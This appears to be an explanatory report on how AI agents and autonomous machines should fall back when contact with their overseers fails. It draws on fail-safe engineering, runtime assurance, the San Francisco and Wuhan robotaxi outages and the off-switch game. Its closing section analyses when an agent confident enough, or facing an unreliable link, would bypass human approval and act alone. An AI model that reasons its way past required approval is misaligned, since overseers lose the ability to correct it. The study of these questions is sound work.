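A plan for when to send messages also determines what an agent can infer from silence. Suppose the copying agent's work fails on 20% of nights, and the link loses 10% of messages. If the agent reports only failures, the chance that the work has failed after a silent night is only about 2%. If it reports only successes, the chance is about 71%. Reporting only failures takes fewer messages, but it is dangerous if the link can stop working unnoticed. The repointing agent would then assume every night that the copying had succeeded, and be wrong on one night in five. With success reports, it would hold back unnecessarily on four nights in five, which is the better mistake if proceeding could do lasting damage.

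### Solvers and learned policies

Exact solvers exist but are useful mainly for small problems. Goldman and Zilberstein describe a generalised form of dynamic programming, developed by Hansen and colleagues, that can solve any Dec-POMDP in principle but is limited in practice by the problem's NEXP complexity. Other methods do not guarantee an optimal plan, and one by Nair and colleagues finds a plan that is only locally optimal. Mahajan warns that a person-by-person optimum can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint plan, so a solver that stops at one may return either a good plan or a very bad one.

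The general theory hasn't removed this barrier. Telsang and colleagues say that finding conditions for the best policies in Witsenhausen's general 1971 model is still an open problem.

Reinforcement learning, which improves policies by trial and error, can handle jobs far too large for an exact solver. Engineers often train the agents together in a simulator, using information about the whole system, and then have each agent act only on its own observations. But agents learn only from situations that come up in training. If every message arrives in the simulator, they never practise acting without one, and they will be nearly guessing in a real outage. The simulator should therefore drop messages, delay them, and block them in one direction only, about as often as the real link does. It should include rare faults more often than they really occur if they would do serious harm.

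### Choosing among simple fallbacks

These results make it unrealistic to expect agents, however capable, to work out the best joint response after the link has failed. They don't prove that a simple fallback, such as "stop at once", is a good one.

Before the night begins, the company can communicate freely with every agent and has time to test plans. Comparing a few plans is also far easier than searching all of them. If each of the two agents has three candidate fallbacks, there are nine pairs to compare. The company could simulate each pair on 10,000 nights. If the cost of a night typically varies by about $500, the average cost for each pair would be accurate to about $5. This would identify the best pair on the list, though there may be a much better one that nobody thought of.

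The company can calculate an upper limit on how much any silent plan could improve on the default. Agents that share everything for free can always ignore what they hear, so the best plan with a perfect link never costs more than the best plan without one. It is also easier to compute. In the morning-rush example, it costs 0.67 and the default costs 2.00, so no silent plan can beat the default by more than 1.33. The best silent plan actually beats it by only 0.50. If the limit were small, the company could stop looking for a better fallback, but a limit of 1.33 is too large to settle whether it should keep looking.

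The simulations should include nights when only one agent has noticed that the link is down. A pair of fallbacks that works well when both agents switch at the same time may do badly if one switches 20 minutes before the other.

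## Choosing between a safe stop and continued operation

Any company's list of fallbacks will probably include "stop at once". Engineers who build trains, aircraft and cars have long experience of when stopping works and have names for the alternatives.

A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state, usually a stop, when something fails. The classic example is a railway signal. A small current through the rails of an empty stretch of track holds a switch closed, and the signal can show green only while the switch is closed. If a train's wheels divert the current, or a broken wire or dead battery cuts it off, the switch opens and the signal turns red. The current serves as a heartbeat whose loss is enough to stop the next train, so nobody has to diagnose the fault or send a message.

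A fail-operational system keeps performing its necessary function after a failure. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so its flight controls have to work this way. Modern airliners carry several flight computers, and if one fails, the others keep moving the control surfaces.

Graceful degradation means giving up functions in stages while keeping the essential ones. If enough sensors or computers fail on an Airbus airliner, the controls switch to a simpler mode. The pilots can still fly the aircraft, but the computers no longer prevent some dangerous manoeuvres.

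Small drones combine these approaches. A typical lost-link routine flies the drone home and lands it, so the drone keeps operating just long enough to reach a place where it can stop. CAP Drone Wiki's *Lost Link*, a checklist for drone crews, tells the crew to announce the loss, try the return-home command and expect the drone to start its programmed routine. It also tells them to check the antenna, move closer while keeping the drone in sight, and prepare for an uncontrolled landing if the link doesn't come back. A crew can't do much of this if the drone is already out of sight, so the programmed routine matters more on longer flights. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that US rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight were still under federal review.

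### What a safe stop needs

Stopping is a safe response to lost contact only if all of these are true:

- A harmless state exists.
- The agent can reach it from its current position without help.
- The state stays harmless for as long as the outage lasts.
- The state is still harmless when many agents stop at once.

Some machines cannot safely stop moving. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a car or a vertical-landing aircraft can stop in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft may have to circle and a spacecraft may have to stay in a safe orbit.

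An agent has to keep enough resources in reserve to reach the harmless state. A drone that is 3 km from home and flies at 10 metres a second needs 5 minutes of battery to return in still air and 10 minutes against a wind of 5 metres a second. If it has 8 minutes left when the link fails, its return-home routine will work in still air but not against that wind.

Safe states also differ in how long they stay safe. A spacecraft can coast in a suitable orbit for months, but a circling aircraft burns fuel and eventually has to land. A train stopped at a red signal is safe from collisions, but its passengers may no longer be safe after six hours in a hot tunnel.

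The condition about many agents is the easiest to overlook because engineers usually test one machine at a time. Suppose a three-lane street has a driverless taxi in each lane, and each taxi spends 1% of its time stopped by a fault. If the faults are independent, all three will be stopped at once about one millionth of the time. But if the taxis all depend on the same mobile network, one outage can stop all three and close the street. Bryant Walker Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the taxis that stopped during San Francisco's power cut were blocking other taxis.

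Stopping partway through the migration works badly because a half-migrated database costs $400 an hour. It is much better to restore the old database fully and stop there. The agents can do this by themselves for $1,000, and the restored database stays harmless for days. But if one outage hits 20 migrations and the agents all start moving data back over the same network, each rollback could take far longer than the company planned.

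### Whether a stop in a traffic lane counts

Carmakers have had to define a safe stop for self-driving vehicles. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known as J3016, calls it a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip.

J3016 also defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At level 4, the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, for instance by using backup power after the main supply fails. An agent whose only fallback is to ask the engineer depends on a person, as a level 3 car does, so it has no fallback once the engineer stops answering.

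The dispute is about where the car may stop. J3016 allows a level 4 system to stop in its current travel path. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) had already pointed out that SAE's definition gives no criteria for an acceptable stop. The paper distinguishes cars that can still leave the lane and park from cars that can only stop in their path. An ISO standard (2024) includes a straight stop and an in-lane stop among its recognised manoeuvres.

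There are good reasons to allow such stops. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* describes a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor, which might do best to halt immediately because steering towards the kerb without seeing what is there could be worse.

Smith objects that the definition is circular. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can reach in the circumstances, every system that can stop always reaches one. A car that can only stop in its lane would then qualify for level 4, and level 3 would have no meaning. In a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith proposed separating the condition a system can attain from the condition people should expect it to attain. The expected condition would be a stop outside the active lanes, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle makes that impossible.

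If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks the road, even a perfect driving system might have to stop in the lane, so a car that stops there has met the expectation. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. In that case the driving system has failed, even if stopping in the lane is the best choice it has left.

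Smith admits that it can be hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. Still, the proposal answers the strongest argument for in-lane stops, because the damaged shuttle could halt immediately, though the stop would not count as a success. Without some minimum standard, a manufacturer could meet the definition more easily by building a less capable car.

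Regulators haven't settled what counts as a safe stop for driverless vehicles. A UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a drafting paper that recommended leaving out an explanation of the fallback requirements, because the group hadn't fully explored how different kinds of vehicle would fall back. Later proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says the rules specify when a vehicle must reach what the drafters now call a "mitigated risk condition", but not its end state, and lists stopping in lane as one possibility. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a drafting paper from April, adds that manufacturers don't have to report a vehicle that reaches this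 condition in an unsafe place, which the text doesn't define.

Smith's distinction is useful for software agents too. Suppose the migration agents freeze halfway because nobody gave them a rollback script. Freezing may be the best they can do, but the company should count it as a design failure, since agents with a script could have restored the old database.

### Taking over while recovery is still possible

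A fallback is useful only if the agent starts it early enough. Engineers handle this with runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism checks a system while it runs and overrides unsafe commands. In one common version, the Simplex architecture, a capable but unproven controller normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simple, trusted controller when necessary.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the switching rule using two sets of states. Admissible states satisfy all the safety limits. Recoverable states are the admissible states from which the trusted controller can keep the system safe from then on. The decision module has to switch to the trusted controller while the state is still recoverable.

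Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, so its state is admissible, but no controller can save it. If the brakes slow a car by *b* metres per second every second, the highest speed from which it can stop within *d* metres is:

*v* = √(2*bd*)

With *b* = 8, a car 50 metres from the wall can travel at no more than about 28 metres a second, or 63 miles an hour, and still stop in time. At 100 miles an hour it needs about 125 metres to stop.

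The decision module also needs a margin, because the state changes between checks. If the module checks twice a second, a car travelling at 28 metres a second covers 14 metres between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common way to add this margin, which is to shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state could move in one time step.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe a case in which this kind of system probably saved a life. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover, but the student was unconscious. The automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up without needing a response from either person, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000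 feet above the ground.

The migration agents can use the same reasoning. Suppose a rollback takes 90 minutes and needs a backup that the storage system deletes at 9 a.m. The agents must start the rollback by 7:30. If they check at 7:00, 7:20 and 7:40, they have to start at 7:20. At 7:40 the database will look the same, but there won't be enough time to finish the rollback before the backup is deleted.

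According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), this guarantee holds only if the trusted controller and the decision module run correctly. The company should therefore keep the rollback script separate from the language model and make sure it can run without the broken link. The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of what the fallback does. Physics provides such a model for a braking car, but the company can only learn how its rollback behaves by testing it on a copy of the database.

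Engineers can't always prove in advance that a backup controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace that proof, and tested this on groups of robots and F-16s. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that check a proposed series of commands at runtime and use a stored safe series if the check takes too long. Before each step, an agent could similarly save a complete, tested way back to a safe state.

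After the trusted controller takes over, the system also needs a rule for handing control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a design latched if the backup stays in control until a set release condition is met, and unlatched if the normal controller returns as soon as the state is safe. A rollback should be latched, because if the agents abandoned it halfway when a single message from the engineer got through, the database could end up in a worse state than before.

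### Steps an agent can't finish or undo alone

An agent should not begin a step that it can neither finish nor undo alone. If contact fails partway through, the agent has no way to reach a harmless state. It therefore leaves the recoverable set when it starts the step, even if the link is working at the time.

Moving the login service could be one of these steps. The repointing agent stops the old database from accepting new passwords, waits for the copying agent to transfer the latest changes, and then directs logins to the new database. If the link fails during the wait and only the copying agent can transfer the changes or unlock the old database, customers can't change their passwords until somebody intervenes.

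An agent that checks the link before starting can still lose it partway through a long task. Suppose the link fails once in 100 hours on average and moving one service takes 10 minutes. The chance of losing the link during any one move is about 1 in 600, but the chance of losing it at least once while moving 40 services one after another is over 6%.

The company can often redesign the step. It could let the repointing agent unlock the old database, or make the lock expire after 15 minutes unless the agent renews it. It could also have the copying agent prepare in advance everything the repointing agent will need to finish alone.

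The rule is only a minimum requirement. The agents could finish the switch-over by themselves, so it passes the rule, but they still need the engineer's approval. An agent also sometimes ends up outside the recoverable set through no fault of its own, like the car that hit the deer. It then has to choose the least harmful action left.

### Repeating the last command or sending none

A machine also has to choose between stopping and continuing on a much smaller scale, when it misses a single command. It can do nothing until the next command arrives, which engineers call "zero", or repeat the previous command, which they call "hold". *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compares the two strategies.

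In the simplest version, a machine has an error *x* that grows by a factor *a* at each step unless a command *u* corrects it:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *ax*ₖ + *u*ₖ

The controller measures the error exactly, but the network loses each command with probability ν. The total penalty is the sum of the squared errors and the weighted squares of the commands that take effect. To compare the strategies fairly, Schenato derived the best controller for each.

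If commands carry no penalty, zero always does better than hold. Starting from an error of 1, the expected total squared error is 1/(1 − ν*a*²) with zero and (1 − ν²*a*²)/(1 − ν*a*²)² with hold. With *a* = 1.2 and half the commands lost, these are 3.6 and 8.2.

To see why, suppose the error is 1 and the controller sends −1.2, which removes the error. If the next command gets lost, setting the input to zero leaves the error at 0, but holding the last input repeats −1.2 and creates an error larger than the original. The best controller for hold avoids this by sending smaller corrections, but then the error lasts longer.

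Hold can perform better when large commands are heavily penalized. The controller then makes small corrections that change slowly, so the previous command is usually close to what the next one would have been. The following penalties come from Schenato's equations with *a* = 1.2. In the heavily penalized case, squared commands have ten times the weight of squared errors.

| Commands | Share lost | Zero | Hold |
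|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 10% | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| Free | 65% | 15.6 | 95.6 |
| Expensive | 10% | 7.81 | 7.42 |
| Expensive | 65% | 86 | 148 |

The hold strategy loses its advantage at high loss rates because the machine repeats an old command too many times in a row. Neither strategy can keep the error under control once the network loses more than about 69% of commands.

An agent that has lost its overseer can also ask whether its last instruction is safe to repeat. "Keep copying at this speed" is fairly safe to repeat for a while. "Add 20% more capacity" was probably a one-off correction, and repeating it five times would multiply capacity by about 2.5.

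Zero input isn't a safe stop, though, because it applies no correction, and in this model an uncorrected error of 1 grows to more than 6 in ten steps. Schenato also assumed that losses are independent and left bursts for later work. An outage is one long burst, so the figures apply better to a link that drops occasional messages.

For longer gaps, Schenato mentions an alternative in which the controller sends several future commands in each message, and the machine works through them if nothing newer arrives. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) does this on a larger scale, testing a server that lets a language model command a drone. In one mission, the researchers killed the controlling program during a survey. Nothing was connected to the server for 243 seconds, but the drone followed its uploaded plan and reached four more points.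 A new controlling program connected when the mission was 96% complete. An agent can keep working from a stored plan during a gap like this as long as the situation stays close to what the planner expected.

### How long to wait before rolling back

The migration agents have a stored plan too, but its last step needs the engineer. Suppose the engineer goes silent at 3 a.m., when the agents have done everything else they can, and they don't know how long the silence will last. If the engineer will reply in 20 minutes, the agents should wait at $400 an hour. If the engineer will be away all day, they should pay the $1,000 and roll back immediately.

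Computer scientists call this a rent-or-buy problem. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis each day or buy a pair. A simple rule is to rent until the total rent equals the price of the skis, and then buy. For the migration, that means waiting $1,000 / ($400 per hour) = 2.5 hours and rolling back at 5:30.

An agent that knew in advance that the silence would last *t* hours would pay the smaller of $400*t* and $1,000. If the engineer returns within 2.5 hours, the rule costs the same. If the silence lasts longer, the rule costs $2,000, with $1,000 for waiting and $1,000 for the rollback. That is twice what the agent would have paid with perfect foresight, and it stays at $2,000 however long the silence lasts.

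No other fixed waiting time has a better guarantee. In the worst case, the engineer replies just after the rollback begins. An agent that waits one hour would pay $1,400 in that case, which is 3.5 times the $400 it would have paid by waiting slightly longer. An agent that waits five hours would pay $3,000, which is three times the $1,000 cost of an immediate rollback.

A good guarantee isn't the same as a low average cost. Take the earlier example in which the silence lasts one hour with probability 3/4 and eight hours with probability 1/4:

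| Policy | One-hour silence | Eight-hour silence | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back at once | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Wait as long as it takes | $400 | $3,200 | $1,100 |
| Wait 2.5 hours, then roll back | $400 | $2,000 | $800 |
| Wait just over an hour, then roll back | $400 | $1,400 | $650 |
| Perfect foresight | $400 | $1,000 | $550 |

A company that knows these probabilities should wait just over an hour. The 2.5-hour rule is for a company that doesn't know them or doesn't trust them. In the earlier example with ten-minute replies, the 2.5-hour rule costs about $299, compared with $224 for the best timeout of 46 minutes. But if the engineer is on an hour-long train journey with no signal, the 46-minute timeout costs about $1,307 and the 2.5-hour rule costs $400.

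Choosing the waiting time at random can improve the guarantee. With the right distribution, the expected cost is never more than about 1.58 times the cost with perfect foresight. But if the two agents chose separately, they would roll back at different times, so the company would have to pick one random waiting time and give it to both beforehand.

Graceful degradation can help more. Suppose the agents can roll back the busiest services first for $200, which halves the waiting cost to $200 an hour, and finish the rollback later for the other $800. They could take the first step after one hour and the second after four. A three-hour silence would cost $400 + $200 + $400 = $1,000, compared with $2,000 under the all-or-nothing rule. The worst case would still cost $2,000.

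The 2.5-hour rule assumes that the $1,000 includes the cost of trying the migration again another night. If it doesn't, the agents will give up too soon. If the rollback also gets more expensive by $100 for every hour of waiting, the guarantee weakens from 2 times the lowest possible cost to 2.25 times. The deadline for recovery still applies. If the engineer goes silent at 5:30, a 2.5-hour wait would end at 8:00, so the agents have to roll back at 7:20 instead.

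A fixed clock time lets both agents start the rollback together without a link. If the engineer replies to only one of them, that agent should record the reply in the shared status table, where its peer can check it before starting.

The agents never compare these options with making the switch-over without approval. On the figures so far, that would always be the cheapest option, because it would end the hourly cost immediately and avoid the rollback. The company could add the expected cost of a bad switch-over to the comparison. If a bad switch-over would cost $200,000, an agent that estimated a 1% chance of a hidden error would expect to lose $2,000 and would hold back, while one that estimated a 0.1% chance would expect to lose only $200 and would go ahead.

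Whether the agent needed approval would then depend on its own confidence. The company requires approval because it doesn't want to rely on that confidence, which can't reflect what only the engineer knows. If the company wants the migration to finish while the engineer is asleep, it can authorize a second engineer to approve it.

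## Two robotaxi outages in San Francisco and Wuhan

Driverless taxis have already used "stop and wait for help" on a large scale. In San Francisco in December 2025 and Wuhan in March 2026, many cars from one fleet stopped in the street on the same evening, and the people meant to help them couldn't keep up.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also request confirmation from a remote worker before going, and they wait until somebody answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and that they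 had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back.

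Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the area affected by the outage. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

Some cars stopped for other reasons, such as traffic jams, so dividing the stoppages by the signals wouldn't give a failure rate. The 96% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it would include a car that drove on after 40 minutes. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

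Some accounts mistakenly give the number of stoppages as the number of vehicles. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA makes the same error. The area had 829 cars, which stopped nearly twice each on average.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the San Francisco outage, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo also delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

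The city warns that its figures are probably too low because staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping, and that it can't always separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension didn't clear the streets because the cars still had to drive somewhere.

When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., they had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic there. This incident doesn't fit Waymo's timeline very well, because it happened well before the surge in requests.

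### Did the mobile network fail too?

Axios reported that the power cut knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted in LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, blamed some of the delays on the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity". People at other robotics companies had guessed the same. But in a later filing, Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests and didn't mention the mobile network.

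The network probably delayed some answers, but Waymo hasn't published anything that would show how many. The proportion matters because extra staff can shorten a queue but can't help a car that has no signal.

### How the queue grows

KQED reported that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars. That can be enough on an ordinary day but far too few in a blackout, because waiting times rise faster than the number of questions.

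An imaginary fleet has 800 cars and 20 helpers, who each need one minute to answer a request. On an ordinary evening, each car drives for an hour between requests. The helpers receive about 13 requests a minute and can answer 20, so hardly any car waits. Then a blackout makes each car ask for help after every 20 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the fleet would make about 38 requests a minute, nearly twice what the helpers can handle. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest make only 20 requests a minute. At that point, 400 cars are driving, 20 are getting help and 380 are waiting, for an average of 19 minutes each.

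So a threefold rise in questions takes nearly half the fleet out of action, even though every car and helper is working as designed. Doubling the helpers to 40 would remove most of the wait, and so would giving the cars an answer that lets them stop asking about dark signals.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance. The city's experience supports them both, because the surge also slowed Waymo's answers on the emergency hotline, according to SFCTA, which delayed people who were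 trying to get the stuck cars moved.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars blocking them belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A traffic officer said there were at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads.

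The doors still opened, but some passengers didn't want to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt. CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* mentions at least three road accidents linked to the stoppage.

Passengers in Wuhan also struggled to get help. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another said that the system repeatedly cut off emergency calls and that they had to ring the hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports.

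The cause is much less clear than in San Francisco. The police gave a preliminary judgement of "system failure", which could cover many kinds of fault. In July, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a Chinese technology column, stated that the cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers and that this had triggered a programmed stop. The column gives no source. Its account is consistent with what a customer service worker told the first passenger, that there was a network fault. But a crash on the servers themselves could have looked the same to passengers.

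Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. By late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), and in September FintecDaily reported that Baidu still hadn't. The lost cloud connection is a plausible explanation, but no official finding supports it. If it is right, Wuhan is a purer case of lost contact than San Francisco, where many cars could reach the helpers' queue but not a free helper.

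### A good stop for one car and a bad one for a hundred

A single stopped car is easy to drive round and quick to clear. A fault shared by several cars can block a street, as it did in the earlier example of three taxis side by side, and can overwhelm the people who have to clear the cars.

Suppose a fleet has 100 cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in any given hour. If the causes are independent, one car stops every ten hours on average. With five crews that each take half an hour to clear a car, one is almost always free. If the cause is shared, all 100 cars stop at once, about every six weeks on average. The same five crews can clear ten cars an hour, so the last passenger waits ten hours, or longer if the crews have to drive through the traffic jam the cars have caused.

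The two fleets have identical records per car, so a company that measures safety by stops per vehicle can't tell which fleet it has. To find out, it would have to identify what all its cars depend on and switch that off in a test, for example by cutting the server connection to a whole simulated fleet.

### Remedies, and what has happened since

Waymo now gets an automatic alert when requests about dark signals surge. It can also mark a region as blacked out and notify the cars there that this is why the signals are dark. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes the company's product director, Chinmay Jain, as saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". The notice in effect approves a whole class of crossings in advance, so fewer requests join the queue. But if the mobile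 network goes down before Waymo sends the notice, a car would need a stored rule, such as treating several dark signals in a row as a blackout.

Waymo also said that it had improved its staffing for large incidents, but it gave the supervisors no figures.

California's new rules followed in April. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an emergency zone electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The 30-second limit covers calls from officials but not the cars' own requests for help.

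Companies must also report when a car becomes immobilised and whether several of their cars were immobilised at once, which can help identify a shared cause. But according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the definition covers only stops in a traffic lane where someone has to retrieve the car or a human has to drive it. More than 1,500 of the stoppages in San Francisco would not count, because the cars eventually drove on. A repeat of December's queue could therefore look minor in these reports.

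The evidence since then is mixed, and none of it comes from another citywide blackout:

- After the fireworks on 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic near San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.
- On 18 November, Waymo cut its fleet ahead of a storm and paused service at about 11 a.m., as The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* recounts. Several cars still caused jams on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.
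- California barred Waymo from freeways from 11 November, after its cars repeatedly entered construction zones, as Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports. This had nothing to do with lost contact, but it is the kind of targeted limit that the April rules allow. Under the 2018 rules, the regulator could only suspend or revoke a permit.

Reducing the number of cars on the road before the storm is the most encouraging of these steps, because it limits how many can stop at once and doesn't depend on reaching them after trouble starts. The July incident points to a separate problem, which is that a car that waits long enough may be unable to move when the road clears.

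China froze new robotaxi permits in April and reviewed the whole industry. Apollo Go was taking bookings again in three districts of Wuhan by August. A mandatory national standard for driving systems at levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The column by 数智研究社 says that the June draft required cars to rely on their onboard systems when communications were poor or remote help failed. If the final text keeps that requirement, it directly addresses what may have gone wrong in Wuhan.

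### What carries over to software agents

The robotaxi outages are a much better guide to why many software agents might stop at once than to the harm that would follow. A company's agents may all run on one language model from one supplier, and an outage there stops all of them. If the automatic system that checks their actions uses the same model, it stops too. But a stopped software agent doesn't block an ambulance. Its owner usually bears most of the harm and, though nobody can undo a 40-minute delay, can often undo the agent's work.

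Other AI agents can also end up in a queue for human help. Suppose 20 database migrations like the one in the earlier example all need approval from the same engineer, who takes 15 minutes to review each. If they came up on separate nights, each would wait 15 minutes at $400 an hour, for a total cost of $2,000. If one fault delayed them all and they reached the engineer together, the last would wait five hours and the total cost would be $21,000.

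The agents can reduce this total cost if they know their places in the queue. A rollback costs $1,000, as much as two and a half hours of waiting. The agents running the first ten migrations will get answers within that time, so they should wait. The other ten should roll back immediately, which reduces the total to $15,500. An agent that knows only that the engineer hasn't replied can't make that choice, so an approval system should show each agent how many requests are ahead of its own.

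Waymo's main remedy, answering the question in advance, applies to fewer cases. It suits dark traffic signals because the rule is the same at nearly every junction and the car can detect on its own whether the way is clear. The engineer could also answer some of the agents' routine questions in advance, such as whether to retry a failed copy. The final switch-over is harder to decide in advance because the right answer depends on the results of that night's checks and on things that only the engineer may know.

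## What an agent may do when nobody can approve

The migration agents never consider switching over without approval, even though it would often be the easiest option. Researchers have used a small game to study when an agent has its own reasons not to act without approval.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it isn't sure whether the action is good, so the two share a goal but have different information.

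Let *U* be the action's value to the human, and let switching off be worth 0. Acting at once is worth E[*U*]. A human who knows *U* and chooses well allows the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting for the human's decision is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is better than both whenever the robot is unsure whether *U* is positive or negative.

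In the migration, say that the switch-over gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1, because of some fault that the engineer would spot:

- Acting now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.
- Asking the engineer is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The difference of 5 is the value of what the engineer knows. It shrinks if the engineer makes mistakes. If they answer wrongly with probability *e*, asking is worth 9 − 14*e*, which is less than 4 when *e* is above about 36%. The difference also shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too sure what an irrational human wants has less reason to let itself be switched off, while one that is too unsure defers so much that it is hardly useful.

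*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that the human has no reason to mislead the robot. An agent in this position can take a "no" at face value, as long as it receives the message.

### When the answer may not arrive

If the engineer's reply arrives with probability *q*, and the agent does nothing without one, asking is worth 9*q*. This is better than acting now only if *q* is above 4/9, or about 44%. An agent that defers only because the engineer's information is valuable will therefore stop deferring when the channel becomes unreliable enough.

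A more confident agent stops asking sooner. If it gives the switch-over a probability *p* of going well, acting is worth 60*p* − 50 and asking is worth 10*pq*.

| Agent's confidence | Value of acting now | Value of asking if a reply is certain | Chance of a reply needed for asking to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0 | 8.5 | 12% |
| 90% | 4.0 | 9.0 | 44% |
| 95% | 7.0 | 9.5 | 74% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.9 | 95% |

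An agent that is 99% confident will act alone even when the link loses only one reply in ten. If the true probability that it is right is 90%, acting is worth 4 and asking is worth 8.1.

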